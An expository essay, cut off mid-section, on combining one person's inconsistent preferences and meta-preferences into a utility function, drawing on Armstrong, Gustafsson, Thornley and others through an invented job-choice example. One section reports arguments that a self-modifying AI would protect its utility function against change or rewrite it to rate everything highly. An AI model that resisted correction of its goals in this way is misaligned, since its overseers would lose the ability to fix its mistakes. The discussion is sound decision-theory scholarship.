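# Building one consistent utility function from a single person's conflicting preferences and meta-preferences

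## The problem and the example used throughout

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. It ranks gambles by the average of their possible outcomes' numbers, weighted by probability. Economists and decision theorists use such functions to describe what a consistent agent wants, and some designers of AI systems write a machine's goal as one. People don't have ready-made utility functions. Their preferences have gaps, contradict one another, change over the years and can shift in response to a well-chosen phrase. People also have preferences about their own preferences. For example, a smoker can want a cigarette and wish that she didn't. The problem is how to combine all of a person's preferences into a single utility function without discarding so many that it no longer represents what that person wants.

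Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician by training who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, made the fullest proposal in a series of online posts from 2018 to 2021. He wanted an AI system to work out what a person prefers and act on it, which requires some way to decide what she prefers when her own answers conflict. Most of the difficulties existed before AI, and any conscientious trustee would face them too.

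### Preferences, utility functions and the vNM axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent rates X above Y. Formal work usually starts from weak preference, written A ≽ B and read as "A is at least as good as B". If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the person strictly prefers A. If both hold, she is indifferent. If neither holds, she has not ranked the pair. We can test whether she is indifferent between two flats or unable to rank them by making one slightly cheaper. If she is indifferent, she will take the cheaper flat, but if she cannot rank them, a small discount may not be enough for her to choose.

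If a person ranks a finite list of options completely and without cycles, we can match the ranking with numbers by giving the worst option 1, the next 2, and so on. For three options, 1, 2, 300 would work as well as 1, 2, 3, because a ranking doesn't show how much better one option is than another. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, measured the sizes of these differences by considering gambles as well as sure outcomes. The vNM axioms, named after von Neumann and Morgenstern, are usually stated as four conditions. L, M and N stand for gambles, and a sure outcome counts as a gamble with one possible result.

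- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. A guest whose host offers tea or coffee can name one or say that either will do.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. A commuter who likes the train better than the bus, and the bus better than driving, likes the train better than driving.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between M and a gamble that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. A diner who ranks a window table above an ordinary one, and an ordinary one above no table, would risk the ordinary table for a good enough chance of the window.
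- Independence: L ≽ M holds exactly when, for any N and any p above zero, "L with probability p, otherwise N" is at least as good as "M with probability p, otherwise N". Someone who prefers opera tickets to football tickets also prefers a raffle for opera tickets to an otherwise identical raffle for football tickets.

According to the vNM theorem, a person's preferences over gambles satisfy all four conditions exactly when there is a function u on outcomes such that L ≽ M if and only if the expected value of u is at least as high under L as under M. The function is unique up to scale and zero point, meaning that the functions that work are exactly those of the form a·u + b, for any positive a and any b.

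Suppose the diner is indifferent between an ordinary table for certain and a 70% chance of the window table with a 30% chance of no table. If no table has a utility of 0 and the window table has a utility of 1, the ordinary table must have a utility of 0.7. If the first two utilities are 20 and 120 instead, the third must be 90. On both scales, the difference between no table and the ordinary table is 7/3 of the difference between the ordinary table and the window table. Changing the scale preserves ratios of differences, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does, but it changes the ratios of the utilities themselves, so "twice as good" has no meaning here.

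The theorem assumes that a person's preferences already meet its conditions and offers no method for repairing preferences that don't. Whether violating the conditions is a mistake is a separate dispute. The best-known argument that it is, the money pump, describes a trader who drains such a person of money through a cycle of small trades.

### Four defects of human preferences

Armstrong's first full attempt at the problem, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), starts from the premise that human values are contradictory, underdefined, changeable and manipulable. These are separate problems, though one person's values can have all of them at once. His running example is a person who loves bacon and wants to stay slim.

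These wishes conflict, but they break none of the four axioms, since the person could still rank every combination of bacon and waistline in a consistent order. Preferences are contradictory in a stricter sense when the comparisons form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Schumm (1987), in which someone compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green one and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one. In each comparison, the two boxes seem equally attractive to her in the other two colours. Each judgement looks sensible alone, but they form a cycle because her judgements of "equally attractive" are inconsistent. She prefers box 1's red ball to box 2's, yet box 3's seems to her as attractive as either.

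Gaps are different because there is no judgement to correct. The encyclopedia entry sorts them by how a person could fill them. She may have a settled preference that she has not yet noticed but could discover by reflecting. She may be able to fill the gap in several ways, with nothing about her now determining which. Or she may be unable to fill it at all, for example when she tries to say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. In the last two cases there is no existing preference to discover, so whoever builds her utility function has to put in something she did not supply.

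This is presumably why Armstrong, in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), called the other three defects relatively easy to deal with, but not this one. His everyday example was an elected leader who starts to govern in an authoritarian way. People think they should resist tyranny and put up with disappointing election results until the next vote, but this situation has features of both, and many people have no view on the mixture until they are in it. His more extreme example was a subspecies of human bred to want slavery strongly without enjoying it. Most people's objections to slavery rest on coercion and misery together, and someone who has never encountered one without the other may have no preference about such a case.

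A person's preferences can change over time without being inconsistent at any given moment. In January, the bacon-lover may see himself as disciplined and care a great deal about being slim. He may then find the diet miserable and by April tell himself that he accepts his foibles. Even if his preferences are consistent in each month, we have no reason to build the utility function from one month's preferences rather than the other's.

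Other people can also manipulate a person's preferences. Armstrong supposes that the same man has never thought about liposuction. He will oppose it if a description begins "lazy people can cheat by..." and favour it if the description begins "efficient people can optimise by...". The wording then creates the preference that the questioner meant to measure. Manipulation works in this example because the man had no preference yet, so gaps in preferences and vulnerability to manipulation tend to occur together.

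### Partial preferences and meta-preferences

Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences, since nobody has a ranking of all possible worlds in their head. A partial preference is a judgement, made within a person's mental model, that compares situations along one feature and holds the rest fixed. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he described someone who is going to the cinema and would rather take a friend along. Her model contains the film, herself, the friend's presence or absence, and almost nothing else. Each partial preference also has a weight, a number that represents how strongly the person holds it.

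Armstrong gave a formal version in *Partial preferences and models*. A list of N numbers describes each possible world. The person's model splits such a description into a foreground part y, which she is thinking about, and a background part z, which she is not. A partial preference then consists of two foreground values, y⁺ and y⁻, together with the judgement that

for every background z, the world y⁺ + z is better than the world y⁻ + z.

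For someone deciding whether to walk or run home, the foreground might be her tiredness and what passers-by will think of her, while the background includes Sweden's GDP and the distance of the Voyager 2 space probe from Earth. Armstrong pointed out that "for every background" has an unstated limit, since the probe's position would matter if it were about to hit her. A partial preference is therefore reliable only in roughly the circumstances its holder took for granted, and this is one source of the gaps.

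He later replaced this formalism but kept the underlying idea. *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* explains that a comparison between two fixed values cannot express a thought as simple as "the more people smile, the better the world is". Philosophers and some economists use "partial preference" in a related sense, to mean a preference in one respect only, such as the beauty or fire safety of a planned building, whereas a total preference takes everything into account. In Armstrong's usage, the judgement must also occur in an actual or imagined episode of someone's thinking.

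A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or how much they should count. People mix preferences and meta-preferences freely in ordinary thought, and Armstrong labels each one in an example from *Simple and composite partial preferences*. In the example, a relic is inside the burning cathedral of Notre-Dame, and ten firefighters could save it, with a 10% chance that all of them die. Armstrong values medieval artefacts and cares about the years of life the firefighters could lose, and he labels both of these partial preferences. He also thinks he should beware of favouring things merely because they already exist, and should treat a 10% chance of ten deaths like one certain death. He labels these meta-preferences. They affect how he counts what he cares about, so they could change his verdict on the relic even if he cared just as much about old objects.

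### Where the project comes from

Philosophers had taken up preferences about preferences long before. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures in the structure of their will, particularly in their ability to form second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have certain desires. He contrasted two drug addicts. One craves the drug and wants not to crave it. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, may also be torn between taking the drug and avoiding it, but does not care which desire wins. Three years later Richard Jeffrey brought the idea into decision theory. In his framework people rank propositions, and "I prefer abstaining to smoking" is a proposition, so a smoker can prefer that it be true while still preferring to smoke. Frankfurt wanted to explain freedom and personhood, and neither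 he nor Jeffrey set out to combine a person's first-order and second-order desires into one function.

In a 2018 post, Armstrong defines the task as extracting a consistent reward function (in this context, much the same as a utility function) from inconsistent data about the values of "a single human". He sets aside conflicts between different people, which he calls the easier case. The function will still reflect the person's attitudes to others, whether she cares about her neighbours or is a bigot. He asks for an adequate result rather than an elegant one, meaning that the outcome should not be disastrous by the person's own current values, and that any value she holds strongly should strongly influence the function unless her other values point firmly the other way.

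More posts followed in 2019, along with a research agenda that June. Under one of them, a reader who knew welfare economics asked how this work connected to the economic literature. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent critic of Armstrong's proposals, replied that vNM utility came closest but assumes a coherent agent, which humans are not, partly because they do not know what their values are or should be. He took Armstrong to be building a vNM or similar function out of "a single human's incomplete and inconsistent preferences and meta-preferences", and doubted that economists had written much about that. Armstrong confirmed the description. He gave portability and stability as his reasons for wanting such a function, without arguing for either. By this he meant that a goal in that form tends to carry over more easily to new situations, and that an agent which improves itself is less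 likely to end up altering it.

Dai's doubt was too strong on one point, since economists have studied how one person's preferences in different respects might combine into an overall ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports work on this from the 1980s and 1990s. Armstrong's project is unusual because it also uses the person's meta-preferences to help determine how to combine the preferences.

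### Ana's choice

Ana, an invented person, is choosing what to do next. This is everything she can say about the choice, with the strengths she reports.

| What Ana thinks | Strength |
|---|---|
| She prefers a research post to a teaching post | 4 |
| She prefers a teaching post to a corporate post | 2 |
| She prefers a corporate post to a research post, because of the salary | 3 |
| She has never compared a year in a monastery with any of the posts | none |
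| She wishes that salary did not steer her | 2 |

The first three lines form a cycle. Read each strength as a difference in utility, and write R, T and C for research, teaching and corporate:

u(R) − u(T) = 4
u(T) − u(C) = 2
u(C) − u(R) = 3

Adding the equations gives 0 on the left, where everything cancels, and 9 on the right, so no three numbers satisfy them all, whatever the scale. The first two equations put research 6 above the corporate post, while the third puts it 3 below.

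Her career would depend on the order in which the offers came. If she first chooses between research and teaching, and then between the winner and the corporate post, she takes the corporate post. If she first chooses between teaching and the corporate post, she ends up in research. If she first chooses between the corporate post and research, she ends up teaching.

The monastery is a gap in Ana's answers, which allow u(M) to be any number. Giving it the same value as one of the posts would credit her with an indifference she has never expressed. It is also unclear which kind of gap this is. She may have a settled view that she would discover with five minutes' thought, or her answer may depend on whether the brochure emphasizes the silence or the cold.

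So Ana violates completeness and transitivity. Continuity and independence are untested because nobody has asked her about gambles. For the same reason, her preference strengths are not yet vNM utility differences, which come from choices between gambles rather than from a person's own estimate of how much she cares. Treating the two as the same quantity is an assumption that could easily be false for a cautious person.

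Her wish about salary violates no axiom, because the axioms cover only outcomes and gambles over them, not opinions about one's own preferences. The wish bears on the preference in the third line, the only one for which she gives salary as the reason, and deleting that preference would remove the cycle. But the wish has a strength of 2 and the preference a strength of 3, and the two numbers may not measure the same thing. Her answers therefore don't settle whether the wish should delete the preference, weaken it or leave it unchanged.

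To get from this table to a utility function for Ana, which Armstrong would write U_H, someone has to do the following.

1. Decide whether a utility function is the right thing to build, since a ranking that leaves the monastery out might serve her better.
2. Collect her preferences and their weights, which means deciding what counts as evidence: what she chooses, what she says or what goes on in her head. In the Future of Life Institute interview Armstrong called this the most important part, because it defines the pieces, although people tend to have stronger opinions about how to fit them together.
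3. Combine the conflicting judgements on one scale.
4. Let her meta-preferences change the result. In the actual calculation this can come before the combining: *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises his procedure as sorting the preferences by level and working from the top down, so that Ana's wish about salary would act on the 3 before anyone combined it with the 4 and the 2.
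5. Extend the function to options she has never compared and to later times, when she may have changed.
6. Check the finished function, and decide what to do if Ana looks at it and says that it is wrong.

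## Whether a utility function is the right goal

Armstrong says he wants a utility function for its stability and portability, not its mathematical elegance. On stability, he claims only that utility functions "seem to be much more stable" than other kinds of preferences when an agent can modify itself. He also expects human preferences to settle into a fixed form before long, and would rather build something stable now than let something unstable drift until it settles by chance. By portability he means moving goals from one agent to another and to new situations.

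Other writers have argued for these claims in more detail, and the argument for stability usually starts with what inconsistent preferences can cost.

### What a cycle can cost

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with an academic in 1955 who is choosing between three contracts. A full professorship pays $5,000, an associate professorship $5,500 and an assistant professorship $6,000. The academic will give up $500 to move up one rank but not $1,000 to move up two, so his preferences form a cycle. The dean charges him $20 for each swap, and after three swaps he holds the contract he began with and has lost $60.

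Ana's preferences form the same kind of cycle. Suppose she holds the research offer and a recruiter controls the other two. She prefers the corporate post to research, so she pays him $20 to swap. She prefers teaching to the corporate post, so she pays another $20, and then a third $20 to get from teaching back to research. She now has the offer she started with and $60 less, and the recruiter can repeat the same trades.

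She could escape this scheme by thinking ahead. If she knows there will be three offers, she can see that swapping to the teaching post will end with her paying to return to research. She prefers the corporate post to a research post that has cost her money, so she declines the swap to teaching.

Gustafsson's answer is to put the payment first. The recruiter tells Ana that if she pays $20 now, he will leave her with the research post. If she refuses, he will offer her the teaching post in exchange for it, and if she refuses that too, the corporate post. Ana reasons backwards from the last offer. She would accept the corporate post then, because she prefers it to research. Refusing the teaching post therefore means ending up in the corporate post, and since she prefers teaching to that, she would accept the teaching post. So refusing to pay means ending up as a teacher. She prefers research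 to teaching, even at a cost of $20, so she pays, although she could have kept the research post for free by refusing all three offers.

This reasoning assumes that at each step Ana considers only the options she can still reach. Gustafsson calls this assumption Decision-Tree Separability, and much of the argument about gaps in preferences depends on it.

He concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational whether or not anyone like the recruiter is likely to turn up. That likelihood does matter to somebody building Ana's utility function, who might reasonably accept a small risk of exploitation to avoid discarding something she cares about. But a cycle causes trouble even without a recruiter. If Ana has all three offers at once, she prefers some other offer to each of them, so the usual rule, to choose an option that she prefers nothing else to, excludes all three. Anyone acting for her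 has to break the cycle somehow.

### Why an agent would keep its utility function

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro extended this reasoning to machines. An AI system that could rewrite itself would have a reason to repair preferences that made it waste resources. Once it had a utility function, it would also have a reason to protect that function from changes. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) explains that an agent whose utility function changes will usually work less effectively towards the goals it had before.

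Write u for the agent's present function and v for a proposed replacement. The agent compares

E[u, if its later choices maximise u] with E[u, if its later choices maximise v],

where E stands for the expected value. If the replacement affects nothing except those later choices, the left-hand side can't be the smaller, since no way of choosing does better by u than one that maximises u.

If Ana drops her salary-based preference for the corporate post, the strengths of her two remaining preferences fit utilities of 0 for the corporate post, 2 for teaching and 6 for research. She would then refuse a pill that would make her love corporate work, because she would foresee giving up research for the corporate post, a loss of 6 by her present utility function. If she keeps the cycle, she has no such fixed standard. While she holds the research offer, the pill would lead her to the corporate post,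 which she prefers. Once she had that post, a pill that made her love teaching would be just as attractive. This example is the strongest support for the claim that Armstrong qualifies with "seem".

Having a utility function doesn't by itself keep an agent from changing its goals, though. Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that self-modification is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and scores them by the utility function it has now. If it scores each possible future by the function it will have then, it has an incentive to give itself one that rates everything highly. If it plans without taking account of self-modification, it may change its goals by accident. Ana's refusal of the pill depends on her both foreseeing the effects and scoring them by her current function.

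Omohundro also allowed for exceptions, mostly in dealings with other agents. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, an AI system vulnerable to blackmail might gain by giving itself an intrinsic dislike of giving in, if the blackmailer could see the change.

Their main point is that an agent's own future self can be one of these other agents. In their example, an agent can have 16 units of money on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday, and it divides the value of any sum by one plus the number of days it has to wait. On Monday, the 16 is worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, so the agent plans to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16. Its preferences are complete and transitive on both days, so a utility function describes them on each day. But on Monday the agent has a reason to rewrite the function it will have on Tuesday. For example,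 it could make the function always count the delay from Monday, so that the sums are still worth 8 and 10 on Tuesday.

The standard economic formula avoids this problem by multiplying value by the same factor for every day of delay, so the relative worth of two future dates stays the same as they approach, unlike under most other formulas. A function built for Ana will therefore be stable only if it fixes how much each date counts and gives no special weight to the current day. That may mean overriding her, since many people do favour the present day.

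Stability also has a cost. An agent that protects its utility function will protect any mistakes in it.

### Moving goals to a new situation or a new agent

Suppose we describe Ana's working life as a list of habits. She catches the 8:10 train, buys lunch from the stall by the gate and goes home at five. If she moves to a city without that train or that stall, the list won't help her decide how to commute or where to buy lunch, because it mixes what she wants with facts about one place. A function that assigns values to arriving on time, eating cheaply and having free evenings still applies, because it describes only what she wants. She can combine it with a map of the new city to work out new habits.

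*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this separation. It treats a goal as a ranking of histories (sequences of observations and actions) or of gambles over histories. The ranking doesn't refer to the environment, which only determines which histories are possible, so the same goal can be combined with different environments. The paper also covers the case where a designer has the goal and a separate agent pursues it, as with Ana and a machine that works for her.

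How easily the goal transfers depends on how much the agent must remember. If a ranking of histories satisfies the four vNM axioms, there is a utility function on whole histories. Most machine-learning systems that learn by reward use something lighter, a number that depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues prove that this requires a fifth axiom. In terms of utilities, putting the same experience t in front of two histories A and B must multiply the difference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), somewhere from 0 to 1:

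u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

Someone might like pasta and rice equally but want rice if she has just had pasta. Without the earlier meal, the difference in utility between the two dishes is 0, and multiplying 0 by any factor can't produce a preference for rice. Her preferences violate the fifth axiom but none of the other four. Many ordinary preferences are like this, so Armstrong lets his synthesised function depend on the past. Such a function will be harder to compute than a simple reward, but it can still be applied in a new city.

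Moving a person's utility function to another agent takes more care when the preferences are about oneself. If Ana wants to understand black holes, a machine that acquires her function should help her understand them rather than read about them itself. The function therefore has to refer to Ana specifically, not to whichever agent is using it. Working out how the function applies to objects she has never encountered is harder, and later sections discuss it.

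The case for portability doesn't require Ana to have exactly one utility function, because she can use two in a new city almost as easily as one.

### Whether the ranking has to be complete

The money pump gives Ana a reason to break her cycle, but it is much less clear whether it also gives her a reason to rank the monastery.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the "coherence theorems" that writers on AI safety have often cited to settle the question. He found none that proves their claim that any agent must either maximise expected utility or be liable to follow a dominated strategy. A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. The vNM theorem and a similar one by Leonard Savage connect expected utility with certain axioms but don't concern dominated strategies. Dutch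 book arguments, which describe sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

A commenter replied with a short theorem about an agent that puts a price on every switch from one possible world to another. If nobody can money-pump the agent, and it would pay to switch from A to B and from B to C, then it would switch from C back to A only if someone paid it. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, and the commenter agreed that an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences. Although they agreed on the mathematics, they still disagreed, mainly about whether anyone had overlooked the point.

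Incomplete preferences can also be money-pumped, in a way Thornley traces to Ruth Chang. Suppose Ana can't rank research against the monastery, and $20 either way doesn't change this. She holds the research offer, and the recruiter offers her the monastery instead. She has no preference against swapping, so she may accept. He then offers to swap back for $20, and again she has no preference against it. If she accepts both times, she has paid $20 for the offer she already had.

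At each step, however, she could just as well have refused. Thornley proposes a policy that removes the danger by ruling out any option she likes strictly less than one she has already turned down. Having given up the research post for nothing, she won't pay $20 to get it back. He argues that the policy never makes her act against a strict preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance and she can predict her own later choices. The policy could do so only by ruling out an option worse than the one she turned down and leaving her with something worse still. But then she would have foreseen that every later option was worse than what she had, and would not have made the first swap.

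Gustafsson has a stronger pump, which relies on Ana being cautious. It works if even $40 isn't enough to settle her choice between research and the monastery. The recruiter will make up to four offers:

1. Pay $20 and keep the research post.
2. Pay $40 and keep the research post.
3. Swap the research post for the monastery.
4. Swap the research post for the monastery and pay $20.

If she accepts an offer, the dealing ends there. If she refuses all four, she keeps the research post for nothing.

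At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse. So if she refuses the third, she risks ending up in the monastery $20 poorer, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to the monastery. If she is cautious, she will therefore accept the third offer. This means that at the second offer she is choosing between the monastery and research at a cost of $40. She can't rank these, so she might pay the $40. Refusing the first offer is then risky, because she could lose $40 instead of $20 and has no prospect of anything she likes better, so she accepts it and pays the $20.

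Thornley's policy also protects Ana from this money pump. If she has refused to pay $20 for the research post, she won't later pay $40 for it, and if she has refused the monastery when it was free, she won't later pay to go there. Knowing this, she can safely refuse the first offer. But the policy makes her choice depend on offers she can no longer take, which violates Decision-Tree Separability. Gustafsson regards such offers as sunk costs, and he defends the principle at length later in the book.

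Thornley's argument is the stronger one for building something that acts for Ana. Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires of an agent at each moment, and it may well be odd for a person to care about an offer that has expired. But a machine can keep a record of what it has turned down, and if the record prevents the loss, the builder needs no further reason to use it. Thornley also notes that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they give someone who rejects completeness no reason to accept those three axioms, though the argument against strict cycles is unaffected.

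Gustafsson makes completeness sound less demanding than it first appears. A calculator can compute the sum of any pair of numbers without storing every sum. Similarly, Ana only needs a disposition to reach an opinion when she compares two options, not an existing opinion about every pair. But she may have no such disposition for the monastery, or one that depends on which brochure she reads.

### Committees and contracts

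John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, had earlier defended incomplete preferences in *Why Subagents?*. His example is an agent that prefers whichever pizza it already has, pepperoni or mushroom. Because it refuses to swap one for the other, nobody can drain it of money through repeated trades, but no utility function over toppings describes it. Wentworth models such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function, that trades only when all of them agree.

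He also describes a "weak utility function", which gives the higher number to whichever of two options the agent prefers, but may also give different numbers to options the agent hasn't ranked. If Ana ranks research above teaching and teaching above the corporate post, we can put the monastery first, second, third or last without contradicting her. That makes four weak utility functions, not counting ties, and her stated preferences don't favour any of them over the others.

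Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argued that agents with incomplete preferences tend to make contracts or commitments that complete those preferences. In their example, the two of them choose a pizza together. Both rank sausage first and cheese last but disagree about the toppings in between.

A simpler numerical example shows what a contract could achieve. Suppose Ana consists of two subagents, each with a veto, one concerned only with how interesting her work is and the other only with her salary. Next year she will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. One adds 10 to interest and takes 1 from salary, and the other adds 10 to salary and takes 1 from interest. Without an agreement, one subagent will veto whichever offer arrives, and both gain nothing. If they agree in advance to accept either offer, each has an expected gain of ½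 × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5. Once bound by that agreement, Ana chooses as if she were maximising the sum of the subagents' utility functions, and there is no longer a gap.

Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences. Under that rule, which he calls a myopic veto, the agent refuses any trade that some subagent ranks below what the agent now has. He agrees that this rule leads to dominated strategies. Suppose Ana could swap research for the monastery and then the monastery for research with a $20 bonus. A myopic veto would block the first swap, and she would miss the bonus. But if she compares whole plans before she starts, she can see that research with $20 is better than research without it. She can make both swaps and still have no view on whether the monastery is better than research.

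The same planning would let her accept both of next year's offers, since accepting both is better for each subagent than refusing both. It would also let her accept only the interesting job, which gives an expected 5 in interest and −0.5 in salary, or only the lucrative one. None of these three plans is better than another in both respects. If she can also choose between plans at random, every plan that no other plan beats in both respects maximises some weighted sum of the two functions. An outside observer might then say that Ana had completed her preferences after all. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether following such a plan counts as having a utility function. In practice, who picks the weights matters more, because Ana's preferences don't determine them.

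### Values without a common scale

On another view, some of the gaps in Ana's preferences are correct, not merely tolerable. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a person's values can be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them, and that a single utility function leaves this out. They think people construct preferences from reasons and values, sometimes trading one value against another and sometimes declining to. They would use a reward function to represent someone's preferences only for narrow tasks where the person is willing to make such trades. For other cases they suggest utilities with several components or a range of values. They think AI systems with a broad remit should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant instead of matching preferences, and that the people affected would have to agree on those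 standards.

This is a more radical objection than Thornley's. If the monastery and research are incommensurable for Ana in their sense, then giving each a number doesn't reveal anything about her. The numbers may still be useful, because she will have to do something next year, and whatever she does will favour one value over the other. But if someone else assigns the numbers, they have made the choice for her.

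Ralph Wedgwood, a philosopher, draws a distinction that helps to place Armstrong here. On one reading that he describes in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, a utility function only redescribes a ranking, so an incomplete ranking has no such function. On another, how strongly someone prefers one thing to another is a psychological fact, and a utility function measures it. A function could then be true of a person whose ranking has gaps, although the vNM theorem couldn't prove it. Armstrong's weights are supposed to be psychological facts of this sort. That helps with preferences Ana has but hasn't stated. It doesn't help with the monastery if she has no attitude to it at all. (Wedgwood himself thinks that rational choice should maximise expected goodness rather than any measure of preference.)

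Ignoring the gaps in a person's preferences carries a practical danger. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that developers who train AI systems on human preferences usually make people pick between two answers, without the option to say they can't compare them. They model a person forced to choose in this way as having two utility functions and mixing them with a weight w that varies slightly from one occasion to the next.

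Suppose one flat beats another by 6 on quiet and loses by 4 on price. With weight w on quiet and 1 − w on price, the quieter flat leads by 6w − 4(1 − w) = 10w − 4, so it wins when w is above 0.4. If w fluctuates around 0.4, the person will sometimes choose one flat and sometimes the other. She will look careless, although her judgements about quiet and price never changed. When one flat is better on both, she will choose it every time.

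Benavoli and colleagues then study a simplified game in which a machine can act at once, do nothing or let the human decide. If the machine treats its estimate of a single utility function as certain and the human's reversals as errors, it never gains by deferring to her. When they allow the human to leave options unranked, deferring to a rational human is never a dominated choice. These results depend on the model, especially its assumption that people combine their values using a weight that fluctuates. But even without the model, forcing someone to choose between options she hasn't ranked makes the gap in her preferences look like noise, and a machine that treats the gap as noise has no reason to ask her about it.

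The same problem affects the best-known evidence that capable AI systems acquire utility functions on their own. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utility functions to their answers. The functions fitted larger models' choices better, and fewer than 1% of the triples of outcomes sampled from the largest contained cycles. This is evidence that such systems don't answer at random, and it suggests that cycles may become rarer as models improve. It is much weaker evidence of completeness, because the models had to pick one outcome or the other. The models also didn't rewrite themselves, so the result has little bearing on why an agent would keep a utility function once it had one.

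### Using a set of utility functions

If neither the money pumps nor the evidence from machines requires a complete ranking, Ana's builder could produce a set of utility functions instead of one. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok supplied the theory in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004). They kept transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, and proved that preferences over gambles which satisfy these conditions correspond to a set U of utility functions, such that

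L ≽ M exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under L as under M, for every u in U.

If the utility functions rank two gambles differently, the person hasn't ranked those gambles. One function is enough only when the person has ranked every pair of gambles.

Ana's utilities are still 0 for the corporate post, 2 for teaching and 6 for research, and we treat her reported strengths of preference as if they came from gambles. The monastery has utility m. Since she has said nothing about it, the set contains one function for every possible value of m. Every function in the set ranks research above teaching, and ranks an even chance of research or the corporate post, worth 3, above a guaranteed teaching post, worth 2. Whether the monastery ranks above or below any of the posts depends on m, so it varies across the set.

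Now suppose Ana says that the monastery would be at least as good as the corporate post. This removes every function with m below 0. The monastery and the teaching post remain unranked, since m could be 1 or 5. But an even chance of the monastery or research is now worth at least (0 + 6)/2 = 3 in every remaining function, so it beats teaching in all of them. Ana's answer settles that comparison without anyone asking her about it. The obvious next question for the builder to ask is whether she would rather spend the year in the monastery or teaching.

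A set of utility functions doesn't resolve Ana's cycle, because her preferences must still be transitive. Someone must first decide how to break the cycle. A set is also harder to learn than a single function, and Benavoli and colleagues expect a machine that uses several utilities to refer more decisions back to the human. If the set is large, one function with extreme values can leave a comparison unsettled even when all the others agree. When the functions disagree and Ana can't be reached, the machine needs another rule, such as leaving things as they are, which also has consequences for her.

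Armstrong's worry about stability has some force here. A machine that needs agreement across all the functions would reject a change to its goals if the results scored worse under every one. But it might accept a change that kept one function and discarded the rest, because the results would score well under at least one function. It could then end up with a single utility function for Ana that neither she nor the builder chose, which is much the same as the drift Armstrong wanted to avoid. The builder could prevent this by choosing one function at the start, or by keeping the set and requiring the machine to ask Ana before it removes any function. The second option suits decisions that can wait for her answer. When the machine must act without her, it will need a single function or a rule that serves the same purpose.

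## Collecting the preferences: what to observe and what to ask

Whether the builder wants one utility function for Ana or a set of them, the numbers must be based on evidence of her preferences. So far that evidence has been what she says. Many economists would rather look at what she does, because choosing usually means giving something up, while stating a preference doesn't. They call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences". The machine learning counterpart is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and computes a reward function that would explain it.

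### Why behaviour is not enough

Suppose Ana has the research offer and swaps it for the corporate post. She may have wanted the corporate post, or she may have wanted the research post and given in to the salary. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation is enough to distinguish between such explanations.

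Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. Her policy π is what she would do in every possible situation, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with it if p(R) = π. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows π completely.

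Even then, every reward function is compatible with her policy, because some planner outputs π whatever the reward function is. The four explanations below all predict Ana's swap.

| What Ana wants | How she chooses | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| To do exactly what she does | She picks the best action | Help her take the corporate post |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | She picks the worst action | Keep her out of the corporate post |
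| Nothing | By reflex | Anything |
| Interesting work | She picks the best action unless a salary tempts her | Help her keep the research post |

The explanation in which she picks the worst action works because two minus signs cancel. If −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. For example, someone who maximises R takes the corporate post when it is worth 1 and research is worth 0, and so does someone who minimises R when the post is worth −1 and research is still worth 0.

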